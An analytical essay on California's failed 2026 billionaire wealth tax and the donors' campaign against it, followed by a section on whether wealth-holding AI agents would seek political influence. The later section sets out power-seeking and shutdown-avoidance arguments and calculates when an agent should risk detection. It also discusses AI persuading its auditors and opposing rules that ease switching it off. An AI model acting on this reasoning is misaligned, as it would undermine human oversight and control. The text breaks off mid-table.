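Most of the money against the tax went through Building a Better California, a group that raised more than $333 million from about 80 donors. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor John Doerr gave around $40 million each, and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe gave $33 million. Jefferson Public Radio puts total donations from very rich opponents at $378.4 million, while the campaign for the tax raised $33.5 million.

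This was cheap for billionaires as a group. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, so opponents spent less than 0.4 percent of what was at stake. Economists at Stanford University expected it to raise only about $30 billion, which would make the share 1.3 percent. The campaign was worth its cost to the group if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by at least 0.4 percentage points under the union's estimate, or 1.3 points under the economists' estimate.

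A single donor has less reason to give, because if the tax failed, every billionaire in the state would be spared, even those who gave nothing. When everyone in a group benefits whether or not they pay, each has a reason to let the others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and Mancur Olson made it famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Suppose, for illustration, that the whole $378 million raised the chance of defeat by 30 percentage points and that every dollar had the same effect. A gift of $1 million would then raise it by 0.08 points. Someone worth $1.1 billion faced a tax of $55 million, according to an analysis cited by Fortune (2026), so giving $1 million would save him about $44,000 on average. The same gift would save billionaires as a group $79 million if the tax would have raised $100 billion, or $24 million if it would have raised $30 billion. Under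 these assumptions, a donor saves more than he gives only if he is worth more than about $25 billion. Collison, whose fortune KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box* estimates at $17.5 billion, would lose money on his donation.

Olson expected groups to overcome this problem more easily if one member has enough at stake to pay even if nobody else does. Brin was such a member in California, where he started the campaign and gave nearly a third of the group's money. But ynet's *הזרימו מאות מיליונים להילחם בגזרה שתוטל עליהם*, an Israeli account of a New York Times investigation, reports that he gave nothing after July and that his staff told other donors it was their turn.

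The donors had several ways of getting one another to pay. Every Tuesday for months, about two dozen of them or their representatives joined a conference call to review polls and advertisements and press one another to give more, according to Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won*. Someone who gives nothing is easier to notice in a small group of acquaintances. Organisers also asked some billionaires for a fixed percentage of their fortunes, effectively taxing them to prevent a public tax. In October, when the campaign was still about $25 million short, one donor offered $13 million if the others raised the same amount, which effectively doubled the value of each additional dollar they gave.

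Donors could also avoid capital gains tax by giving shares that had risen in value instead of cash, according to The Irish Times' *Stripe's Patrick Collison is on the front line of billionaires' war* (2026), which republished the investigation. A founder who owed 30 percent of the proceeds in tax would have had to sell $1.43 million of shares to give $1 million in cash.

Even with these methods, many billionaires gave nothing to the group. California had at least 200 billionaires, and some of the group's 80 donors were not billionaires. The campaign supports Winters's claim that very rich people will unite against a threat to their wealth, but it also shows that uniting takes effort. They succeeded partly because there were so few of them and a handful had billions of dollars at stake.

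### Leaving California

A billionaire could also avoid the tax by leaving the state before 1 January 2026. Brin moved to Nevada in late 2025. His fortune was $284 billion in August 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google co-founder Sergey Brin spending more than $100 million* (2026), and a 5 percent tax on that would be $14.2 billion. If the state accepted that he had moved in time, leaving would have saved him more than a hundred times what he gave to the campaign, though it would have saved nothing for billionaires who stayed.

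The Stanford economists estimated that billionaires who had already left, including Brin, his Google co-founder Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, took about $540 billion with them, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax*. This was 30 percent of California's billionaire wealth. These departures explain only part of the gap between the two revenue estimates. The remaining 70 percent would be about $1.26 trillion, and 5 percent of that is $63 billion, so the economists must have expected further losses to arrive at $30 billion. According to a summary by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, many more billionaires may have left without announcing it. Owners might also have found ways to lower the taxable value of their assets.

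The summary also argues that the state would have lost money overall, because people who leave stop paying income tax. This seems doubtful on the available figures. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the wealth tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and probably reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing $1 billion every year forever is equivalent to losing $20 billion today, less than even the low estimate of what the tax would raise.

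Another set of figures gives a similar result. Economists who supported the tax, including Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, calculated that billionaires paid California income tax equal to 1.6 percent of their $1.4 trillion gain in wealth between 2019 and 2025. That is about $3.2 billion a year, and 30 percent of it is just under $1 billion. But this is an average, and the state could lose much more if a few people left just before selling many shares.

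Owners can sometimes keep control of a company without leaving. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta and faced a possible tax bill of more than $11 billion, agreed with the company on a plan for new non-voting shares. He could sell these to pay the tax and keep his voting control, much as the Wallenbergs used different classes of shares in Sweden. In return, he promised to live for eight years wherever Meta has its executive offices, which are now in California.

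Departures also helped the campaign against the tax. California's budget depends heavily on income tax from rich residents, so Governor Gavin Newsom had reason to oppose the tax even if no billionaire gave him anything. The Los Angeles Times' *Google co-founder Sergey Brin confronted Gavin Newsom* (2026) reports that Brin told Newsom at a Christmas party that he was leaving, an example of what opponents were warning about. People who can take their wealth elsewhere therefore have some political influence before they spend any money on politics, much like the Americans who moved theirs into tax-exempt bonds in the 1920s.

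### Whether money decided the vote

The opponents spent about ten times as much as the supporters, and the polls suggest their advertisements may have helped. A Berkeley poll in September found 45 percent for the tax, 42 percent against and 13 percent undecided. In November, 47 percent voted for it and 53 percent against. If few people who had already decided changed their minds, most of the undecided voted no. John Matsusaka, an economist who studies ballot measures, said before the election that money doesn't change people's votes on core issues such as abortion but that campaigns can use it to exploit uncertainty, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

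The advertisements suggested that a tax on billionaires could spread to ordinary retirement accounts, which gave people a reason to be uncertain. According to Fox LA's *California Prop. 40 fails*, about seven in ten voters aged 65 and over said they had voted against the tax, while most voters under 30 supported it. This is consistent with the advertisements having worked, but older voters may have disliked the tax anyway, and undecided voters often reject unfamiliar ballot measures.

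The campaign also kept its donors out of sight. Its polls showed that Californians had a low opinion of billionaires, and according to a confidential memo, other supporters had to be the face of the campaign. Teachers and firefighters appeared in the advertisements. Organisers hired a firm to make social media videos that resembled news with a left-wing slant. Winters's point that visibility is dangerous for the rich applies here in a mild form, since voters might have been harder to persuade if they had known who was paying.

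But many opponents were not rich. Newsom was among the tax's earliest critics and tried to keep it off the ballot. In June the union offered to lower the rate to 2 percent, but his office still refused to support the tax. The California Teachers Association, Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association also opposed it, as did Xavier Becerra, whom voters elected to succeed Newsom. Democrats who might have dismissed a billionaire's advertisement could hear similar arguments from politicians and organisations they trusted. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the tax. Its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said this opposition had made the measure harder to pass than if supporters had faced only billionaires, according to an Associated Press report republished by WFTV.

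An earlier vote suggests how much a governor's opposition can matter. In 2022 Californians voted on a 1.75 percent tax on incomes over $2 million to pay for electric vehicles and wildfire prevention. Newsom opposed it, although his party supported it, and nearly 58 percent of voters rejected it. Hirneisen reports in *California voters reject tax hike on millionaires to fund EV incentives* that opponents spent tens of millions of dollars, according to the tax's supporters, but that the supporters also had millions from the ridesharing company Lyft. The 2026 wealth tax did better, although its supporters had much less money than its opponents. The taxes were different, but the comparison makes it hard to believe that spending alone defeated the wealth tax.

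Money more likely decided the vote on the ban. Wealthy donors paid to put Proposition 42 on the ballot and spent about $159 million promoting it, largely as protection for retirement savings. It led by only 2.6 points, so it would have failed if about 1.3 percent of voters had switched from yes to no, while the tax would have passed only if 2.8 percent had switched from no to yes. But money did not guarantee success for similar measures. Building a Better California also sponsored Proposition 41, which could have voided the tax through new rules on state taxes and spending, but stopped funding it in September, according to Paviour in *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes*. Nearly 55 percent of voters rejected Proposition 41.

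### Other taxes on the rich

On the same day, voters in Washington upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income over $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted a graduated income tax with a rate of 8.4 percent on income over $1 million. In California, about 60 percent voted to make permanent the higher rates on individual incomes above roughly $371,000, which Ynetnews reports should preserve between $5 billion and $15 billion a year in revenue. These results suggest that the rich do not have a veto over higher taxes.

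Billionaires had less reason to fight the income taxes, though, because someone whose wealth is mostly shares can become much richer without reporting much income, as long as he doesn't sell. Those taxes fall partly on surgeons and lawyers with high salaries, which they cannot avoid reporting. The very rich therefore concentrated their spending on fighting the tax that affected them most, and voters passed taxes that also affect the merely affluent. This fits Winters's account of how the two groups' interests differ.

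It also fits a simpler explanation. Voters were familiar with income taxes, but no American state had ever imposed a tax like Proposition 40. The campaigns in Washington and Colorado also cost much less than the one in California, so the results cannot show whether voters preferred taxing income to taxing wealth or saw fewer advertisements against the income taxes.

Swiss voters have rejected taxes on large inheritances by much wider margins. In November 2025, about 78 percent voted against a proposal by the Young Socialists to fund climate policy with a 50 percent tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. In 2015, 71 percent rejected a 20 percent tax on inheritances above 2 million francs. Advertising might explain a margin of a few points, but it is unlikely to have changed the minds of more than a quarter of voters. Opponents of the 2025 proposal warned that rich people would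 leave and that heirs would have to sell family companies, and voters may have found this convincing.

Yet every Swiss canton already taxes wealth each year, mostly at rates below 1 percent. Switzerland's billionaires therefore keep their fortunes while paying a kind of tax that California has now banned. Swiss voters have rejected a large inheritance tax but accept a small annual wealth tax, so a vote against one tax on the rich is weak evidence that the rich control tax policy.

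### Why the rich don't spend more

The opponents' spending in California was enormous compared with an ordinary campaign but small compared with what they stood to lose. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, describes the same pattern in national politics. Candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, or roughly $1 for every $600 the federal government spent that year. If donations could buy government decisions, companies and rich people should have competed to give far more.

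"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) argues that political spending is low because donations mostly don't buy decisions. The paper reviews about 40 studies of how donations affect votes in Congress, most of which found no clear effect. Most of the money also came from individuals, usually in small amounts. The paper concludes that people donate mostly to take part in politics, much as they might give to a charity, rather than as an investment.

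This explanation needs updating, because a few donors now give far more than anyone did in 2000. Elon Musk spent about $250 million on the 2024 election, according to Reich's opinion piece *Sergey Brin Is Making the Case*. By April 2026, very rich donors had put more than $270 million into California politics in that election cycle. But total spending is still small compared with the government's budget. OpenSecrets, which tracks American political money, projected that the 2024 federal elections would cost about $15.9 billion, or roughly $1 for every $425 the government spent that year.

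California's experience suggests that rich people spend little on politics partly because they rarely face a serious threat. Before this campaign, Brin had not given money in a California election since 2010, when he mostly supported climate causes. He began again when the union proposed a tax that could have cost him billions. Average spending is therefore a poor measure of what rich people would do if they were in danger.

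Gaining influence through a candidate is also harder than buying advertisements. Brin and several other tech billionaires gave millions of dollars to Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, who was running for governor, but in April his support was still below 10 percent. Tom Steyer, who campaigned for higher taxes on fellow billionaires, had spent more than $140 million on his own campaign by then, and he did not become governor either. A donor to a ballot measure campaign pays for arguments about a specific tax and doesn't need to trust a politician to keep promises.

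American law sets no ceiling on donations to ballot campaigns, so legal limits cannot explain why opponents of the wealth tax didn't spend more. Free riding probably explains part of it. Another reason is that additional advertising eventually persuades few new people. A campaign already spending $1 million a day in its last weeks may have had little use for another $500 million, even with $30 billion at stake.

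### Property, income or ideology

A wealth tax falls somewhere between seizure and an ordinary income tax. If the state takes a fraction τ of an asset every year, the asset is worth

V = y/(r + τ)

A yearly wealth tax replaces the seizure hazard h in the earlier formula, so a 1 percent tax lowers an asset's value exactly as much as a 1 percent yearly chance of losing all of it. At a discount rate of 5 percent, either one lowers the value as much as a tax of about 17 percent on the asset's income.

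A one-time tax of 5 percent does much less damage, costing the owner as much as a permanent seizure risk of about 0.26 percent a year. But some donors told The New York Times that they didn't believe the tax would happen only once. If the state repeated it every ten years, the tax would take roughly 0.5 percent a year and lower the asset's value by about 9 percent.

Legally, though, Proposition 40 was a tax under general rules. The owners would have kept most of their wealth, and no rival or official would have received their companies. So opposing it was mainly income defence, even though the tax was on assets. Property defence mattered more to founders such as Collison, whose wealth is mostly in a private company. He couldn't easily sell Stripe shares to pay the tax, and a founder who has to sell may also lose some control.

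Ideology also played a part. Some donors opposed the tax on principle even though they were not rich enough to owe it. Brin, who was born in Moscow, compared the tax to the society his family had fled and said he didn't want California to adopt socialism, as Dolan and Iyer report in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. He also gave his $102 million after moving to Nevada, when he may no longer have owed anything. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang supported the tax, although he would have owed around $10 billion on his fortune of about $200 billion.

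Brin may still have had a financial motive. California could have disputed whether he had really moved in time, and other states might have copied a successful tax. An internal campaign document described the aim as a defeat decisive enough to deter other states from trying, which would protect billionaires in Nevada as well as in California.

The donors' other politics also suggest that money is the main motive. Doerr is a long-time Democratic fundraiser, while Thiel has supported Republicans. An adviser to Schmidt told Fortune (2026) that opposing the tax was Schmidt's only current involvement in politics. Schmidt complained privately that the additional ballot measures complicated the fight, but he kept giving.

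The size of the gifts also fits this explanation. By KTVU's estimates of their fortunes, Collison gave about 0.19 percent of his, Schmidt about 0.06 percent and Brin about 0.04 percent. Collison, who would have had particular trouble raising the cash, gave the largest share, and Brin, who had already left, gave the smallest. Three donors are too few to settle the question, but if they had given mainly because of ideology, there would be no obvious reason for Collison's share to be more than four times Brin's.

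## The argument that wealth-accumulating AI agents would seek political influence

California's billionaires spent money on politics because a new law could have taken part of their wealth. A computer program that controlled a fortune might face similar threats. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as trading shares, renting computers or writing to people, with little human supervision. The argument that a wealthy agent would turn to politics has five premises:

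1. Money, energy and computers are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will acquire them.
2. Others can take these resources away.
3. States decide who may hold resources, and can protect a holder or dispossess it.
4. Influence over a state lowers the risk of losing resources, at an acceptable cost.
5. A capable agent will recognise this and act on it.

If all five premises are true, a capable agent with substantial resources will seek political influence, whatever its final goal. The first, second and fifth come from early writing about AI. The third and fourth are claims about politics that are not found in that writing.

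### What Omohundro and Bostrom wrote

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. These include protecting themselves from harm, guarding their goals against modification, and acquiring resources. The published version, Omohundro (2008), opens with a chess-playing robot. He writes that unless its designers take special care, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

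Omohundro explains why in a later article for Self-Aware Systems. A robot that values only winning games has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it cannot win once unplugged. It has a reason to prevent the loss of its resources too, which leads to the second premise. The defences Omohundro lists are mostly technical. The robot could strengthen its body, store its data in several places, guard against hackers, or create copies and "proxy agents" that promote its goals. These resemble the guards and diversified investments that protect a rich person's fortune, and none of these defences requires help from politicians.

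In the article, Omohundro discusses law only as a restraint on AI. He recommends a legal and enforcement system for machines, modelled on the one that restrains human criminals. He does not discuss whether a machine that guards its data against hackers would also try to change the laws that restrain it.

Bostrom notes that people often accumulate wealth to gain status and influence. He thinks an AI would often have reason to eliminate threats to itself and to spend resources on defences. But his main example is a "singleton", a superintelligent agent that has no serious rivals or opposition and can decide global policy alone. A singleton would not need to lobby a government, because no government could stop it. For agents that may have powerful rivals, Bostrom says strategic considerations complicate the reasoning in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

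Bostrom gives the fifth premise only partial support. He expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them, but he warns that this does not make their particular actions predictable, since they may think of methods that nobody else has considered. Lobbying is one way to protect resources, but an agent that accepted the first three premises could hide its money instead.

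The third premise holds only while states are stronger than the agent. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a future in which AIs enforce property rights among themselves. Such AIs might not need human courts. The argument therefore applies best to agents that can manage a fortune and understand politics but could not defend the fortune against a government by force.

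The fourth premise is the most doubtful, if evidence about rich people applies to AI agents. Backing parties and owning media seem to have helped Ukrainian oligarchs keep their wealth, but funding the opposition contributed to Khodorkovsky's ruin.

### What the formal models prove

Two mathematical papers tried to make the early arguments more precise. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to regions, and these determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent cares only about how things end, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region:

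U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value the agent places on that state. The agent always chooses a strategy with the highest possible total.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, which might be where humans live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions there that yields new resources and eventually recovers any it uses. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If a cheap lunch would supply everything needed for a plan that achieves more elsewhere than the agent could without any of the region's resources, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

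The result can hold even if the agent cares somewhat about the region. Let Δ be how much more the agent values the best possible outcome there than the worst. The agent will still extract resources if the plan is worth more than u + Δ. If u is 10 and the plan is worth 14, the agent will extract resources when Δ is 3, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it will when Δ is 5.

The theorem shows that the agent will take something, but not how much. In a simpler example, each region is a row of bits, each of which starts as 0, 1 or ruined. The agent can burn a usable bit, permanently ruining it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. As long as those regions start with enough 0s, it burns all, or all but one, of the usable bits in a region it doesn't value.

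This model contains no state, law or property. The agent takes whatever it can use and trades only while trade brings in more than force would. It has nothing to defend, because any resources it leaves unassigned are still there at the next step. The hazard h of those resources being seized, in V = y/(r + h), is therefore zero.

A government could be one of the regions. If a lobbying campaign returned more resources than it used, it would count as a "cheap lunch", and the theorem could apply to it. But the fourth premise asserts that lobbying does return more than it uses, so the theorem cannot prove that premise without assuming it.

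Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied which actions are best for most goals. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which carries a reward, and it maximises its total reward over time. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures its patience. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, so γ equals 1/(1 + r). They define the power that a state s gives the agent as

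POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s, with later rewards discounted. E is the average over many possible ways of assigning rewards to states. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets before it acts, and the first factor turns the total into an average per step.

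Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that can stay in the better of two states can expect two-thirds, and one that can stay in the best of nine can expect 0.9. Power in this sense measures how valuable an agent's options are when its goal is not yet known.

Turner and colleagues then compare two actions, the first of which leads to futures that include a copy of everything the second offers, plus something more. Whenever a set of rewards makes the second action better, swapping the rewards between matching states makes the first one better. The first action is therefore optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards as the second.

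Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave. Suppose a perfectly patient agent can end up shut down or in one of three other states, where it can remain for ever. If each of the four is equally likely to carry the highest reward, shutdown is the best outcome in only one case in four. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward would tend to avoid shutdown.

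"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" models a single agent in a world without a state, law or property. The paper proves results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectures that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. It also defines power much more broadly than political power. An agent with a large bank balance might have a great deal of power in this sense without being able to influence any official.

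The result does not show whether an agent should lobby. Successful lobbying could give the agent more options, but people might notice and switch it off. The futures open to an agent that lobbies therefore need not include a copy of those open to one that doesn't. Tarsney proves more generally that no convergent instrumental goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. He thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but such agents would have the least need to lobby.

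### How patience raises the stakes

People usually prefer income now to income in fifty years, partly because they don't expect to live that long. An AI agent with a goal that never ends might have a discount rate close to zero, which would make small risks much more important to it. The table starts with a seizure hazard of 0.1 percent a year and shows how an asset's value changes if political influence removes or doubles that hazard.

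| Discount rate r | Value at h = 0.1% | Influence cuts h to zero | Influence raises h to 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.6y | 20y (up 2%) | 19.2y (down 2%) |
| 1% | 90.9y | 100y (up 10%) | 83.3y (down 8%) |
| 0.1% | 500y | 1,000y (up 100%) | 333y (down 33%) |

For an owner with a discount rate of 5 percent, removing or doubling the hazard hardly changes the asset's value. For an agent with a rate of 0.1 percent, removing the hazard doubles the value, and the agent could spend up to half of the asset's income on this every year without ending up worse off. But if influence makes enemies and doubles the hazard, the agent loses a third of the value. A lower discount rate therefore increases both the possible gain and the possible loss from seeking influence, and whether influence raises or lowers the hazard depends on politics.

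A more patient agent does need less confidence that seeking influence will succeed. Suppose that influence will either remove the hazard or double it, and that the agent maximises the average outcome. With a discount rate of 5 percent, it should seek influence only if it thinks the chance of success is above 49 percent. With a rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold falls to 25 percent, because the agent stands to gain 500y and lose only 167y. If success only halves the hazard, the thresholds rise to 66 and 50 percent respectively.

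Some AI agents would have only short-term goals. An agent that aims to earn as much as possible by Friday, for example, has no use for money the following week and no reason to influence a law that takes effect next year.

### How an AI agent differs from a rich person

An AI agent cannot own anything in its own name under current law, and several American states have moved to make this explicit. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, the status that lets a company hold rights. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists the same four and counts twelve states where legislators have introduced related bills since 2022. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), however, describes Tennessee's bill as still pending, and notes that Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to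 2 in March 2026.

Some proposals deal directly with wealth. A Missouri bill would forbid AI systems to hold title to land, intellectual property or digital assets, or to serve as a company's officer, director or manager (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). As introduced, Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from obtaining legal personhood. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue instead that AIs should be allowed to make contracts and hold property.

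An AI agent can control assets that belong to someone else. If it trades from a company's account, the company can legally empty that account at any time. The agent has even less protection than the Jews of medieval England, who could at least sue their debtors in the king's courts. Better courts or lower taxes would mainly benefit the assets' owner. To secure its own position, the agent would need the state to recognise it as an owner, a much larger request than a billionaire makes when he opposes a tax.

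A rich person who loses a company may have other assets, and can start again. For an agent, shutdown can mean losing everything at once. Let s be the yearly chance of shutdown. The value of an asset to the agent is then

V = y/(r + h + s)

Suppose people are likely to replace the agent with a newer one soon, so that s is 50 percent. Even if the agent's discount rate is only 0.1 percent, eliminating a seizure hazard of 0.1 percent would raise V by just 0.2 percent, while cutting s from 50 to 25 percent would almost double it. If such an agent turned to politics, it would have far more reason to oppose rules that make it easy to switch off than to defend property rights.

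An agent loses less from being shut down if another system keeps using its resources for the same goal. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so the survival of a particular copy may matter less to an agent than the survival of its goal. Copying could also let an agent move to another country if one government threatened it. But a copy needs a computer to run on, and a large data centre, like an oil well, is hard to move.

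Companies offer a way around the ban on ownership. A company can own property, sue and hire lobbyists, and an agent that manages the company's investments may benefit from all three. A human director would still have to approve the lobbying, but he might do so on the agent's advice, especially if its earlier advice had made him rich. Although the Missouri bill would stop an AI from becoming the director, it would be hard to keep a human director from doing whatever an AI recommends.

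Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the agent or the company was seeking influence. According to the argument, the agent would seek influence to protect its resources even if nobody had told it to. But if a trading firm tells its agent to write letters opposing a new tax, the firm is using the agent to defend its own wealth.

An AI agent might be able to prove that it will stay out of politics, which a tycoon cannot do. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others verify the change. A government that could check this would have less reason to act against the agent early. But no one can yet reliably inspect an AI system's goals, so for now officials would have to trust its promise, as they would a tycoon's.

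### What influence might cost

Persuading people is one way to gain political influence, and AI may make it much cheaper. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours.

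The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

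The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. AI may therefore be less of a threat to lobbyists who talk to ministers in person than to those who work by email.

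The debaters earned £30 an hour plus an average bonus of about £8.50 per conversation, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £15.50, not counting preparation. If an AI conversation cost 10 pence (an invented figure), the same money would buy 155. This supports the fourth premise's claim that influence is affordable, at least where it depends on public opinion. It is weaker evidence about influence over governments, because the experiments did not test officials, who have advisers, party loyalties and careers to consider. The people in the experiments had also agreed to talk, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will reply.

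An agent's rivals can use the same technology. In California, cheap persuasion might have helped the wealth tax's supporters more than its much richer opponents. If everyone has access to equally persuasive systems, an agent may have to spend money on persuasion just to keep the influence it has, much as owners in Sonin's model pay for private protection because others do.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with goals its makers did not intend could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Persuading them might protect an agent better than campaigning about property law, since they may decide whether it keeps running. But the AI systems in the experiments argued for positions that researchers had assigned, so the results do not show that an AI would try to influence anyone on its own initiative.

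For an AI agent, the main drawback of seeking influence may be the risk of discovery. A secret campaign that eliminated a 0.1 percent yearly chance of seizure but raised the yearly chance of shutdown by 0.2 percentage points would leave the agent worse off, even if the campaign cost nothing.

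## Objections to the AI argument and the evidence so far

A wealthy AI agent might benefit from political influence and still not seek it. It might value something that seeking influence would damage, or its goal might need little protection. Critics have mostly raised these possibilities against the bigger claim that AI agents would try to take power from humanity. Lobbying is a much smaller step, so some of the criticisms are weaker against the claim that a wealthy agent would lobby.

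### Usefulness and pursuit

Thorstad splits Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. The first, which he calls Goal Realization, is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first. Thorstad objects that agents usually care about several things at once. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

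Similarly, an agent might not seek political influence even when it would be useful. For example, an agent that manages a pension fund and values honesty may not bribe a regulator, even if the bribe would make the fund safer.

Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that many agents would pursue some goal so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument about political influence doesn't depend on that claim. Many people who would never rob a bank give money to candidates, and an agent with similar scruples might refuse to pay a bribe but still write to a senator. His objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that agents would use bribery and blackmail than to doubt that they would lobby legally.

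He also gives a reason to expect scruples in capable AI systems. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent, with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system that answers a moral question well may still behave badly when nobody asks one. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the paper, separates moral understanding from moral motivation. He argues that anyone who expects AI systems to lack the motivation has to give reasons, which seems fair, but so does anyone who expects them to have it.

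Training can also give an agent a goal its designers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. An agent trained to trade in markets where friendly officials helped might similarly come to value their goodwill for its own sake. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts they would grow large enough to make an agent sacrifice humanity. But a much smaller error could be enough to make an agent lobby.

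A more persuasive objection concerns the mathematics. Turner and colleagues' result rests on counting the ways to arrange an agent's rewards. For example, if an agent values honest dealing at 10, lobbying at 2 and bribery at −50, there are six ways to assign those values to the three actions, and honest dealing has the highest value in only two. But training that rewards honesty and punishes bribery does not make all six equally likely, so the count is weak evidence about the agent that training will produce.

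In a related thought experiment, Thorstad replaces Turner and colleagues' shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander through forever but never leave, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that agents would tend to go there. But a sensible agent would notice that the states are much alike, so the number of states an action leads to is a poor guide to whether the agent will choose it. Political office can be like Dreamland. A member of China's CPPCC can join committees and make speeches, but these options are worth little if none of them changes what the party leadership decides.

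The best reply to Thorstad builds on one of his own complaints, that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Taking the designers into account may strengthen the argument about politics. Nearly everyone wants AI agents that won't rob banks, but a company that already lobbies has no reason to train its agents to dislike lobbying, and may reward them for doing it well. However, such an agent might lobby only because its employer taught it to, which is not the motive described in the argument.

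### When money and influence have no ranking

Tarsney asks what anyone could predict about an agent whose goals are completely unknown. He represents its situation as a tree of choices and chance events, where each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Any plan the agent follows gives each outcome a probability, and he calls these probabilities, taken together, a lottery. The agent assigns each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and chooses the lottery with the highest average value. In this model, having more power means being able to choose from a wider range of lotteries.

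Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing its values at random under three conditions. Every outcome must have the same chance of receiving a particular value. Every range of values must be possible. There must be no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, because it would then have no goal.

In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more. Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose the first position, because the agent gives up nothing by doing so and the additional lottery is the best one for some goals. If the first position widens the agent's choice in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, since they help with almost any goal, though he admits that this is an idealisation. He therefore finds some truth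 in the claim that power is a convergent goal, and his result supports the premise that agents with very different goals will gather resources.

An agent in this stronger case will also accept some risk to gain more power. Suppose it expects a value of 0.6 from its present position and 0.7 from a more powerful one, but 0 if people catch it seeking more power and shut it down. It should seek more power if it thinks the chance of getting caught is below about 14 percent.

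However, real positions rarely offer everything their alternatives do. An agent that spends money on lobbying can't spend the same money on computers. Tarsney's proof that no ranking covers every pair of options is easy to adapt to money and influence.

Suppose four types of battery are competing to become a country's standard, and an agent's plans depend on which one wins. The agent can spend its resources on influence and persuade the government to ban any one type, leaving the other three equally likely to win. Or it can invest its money in any one type, which will then have a 1 in 2 chance of winning, while each of the others has a 1 in 6 chance. The table shows the chance that a battery the agent can use will win.

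| | Influence (ban one type) | Money (invest in one type) |
|---|---|---|
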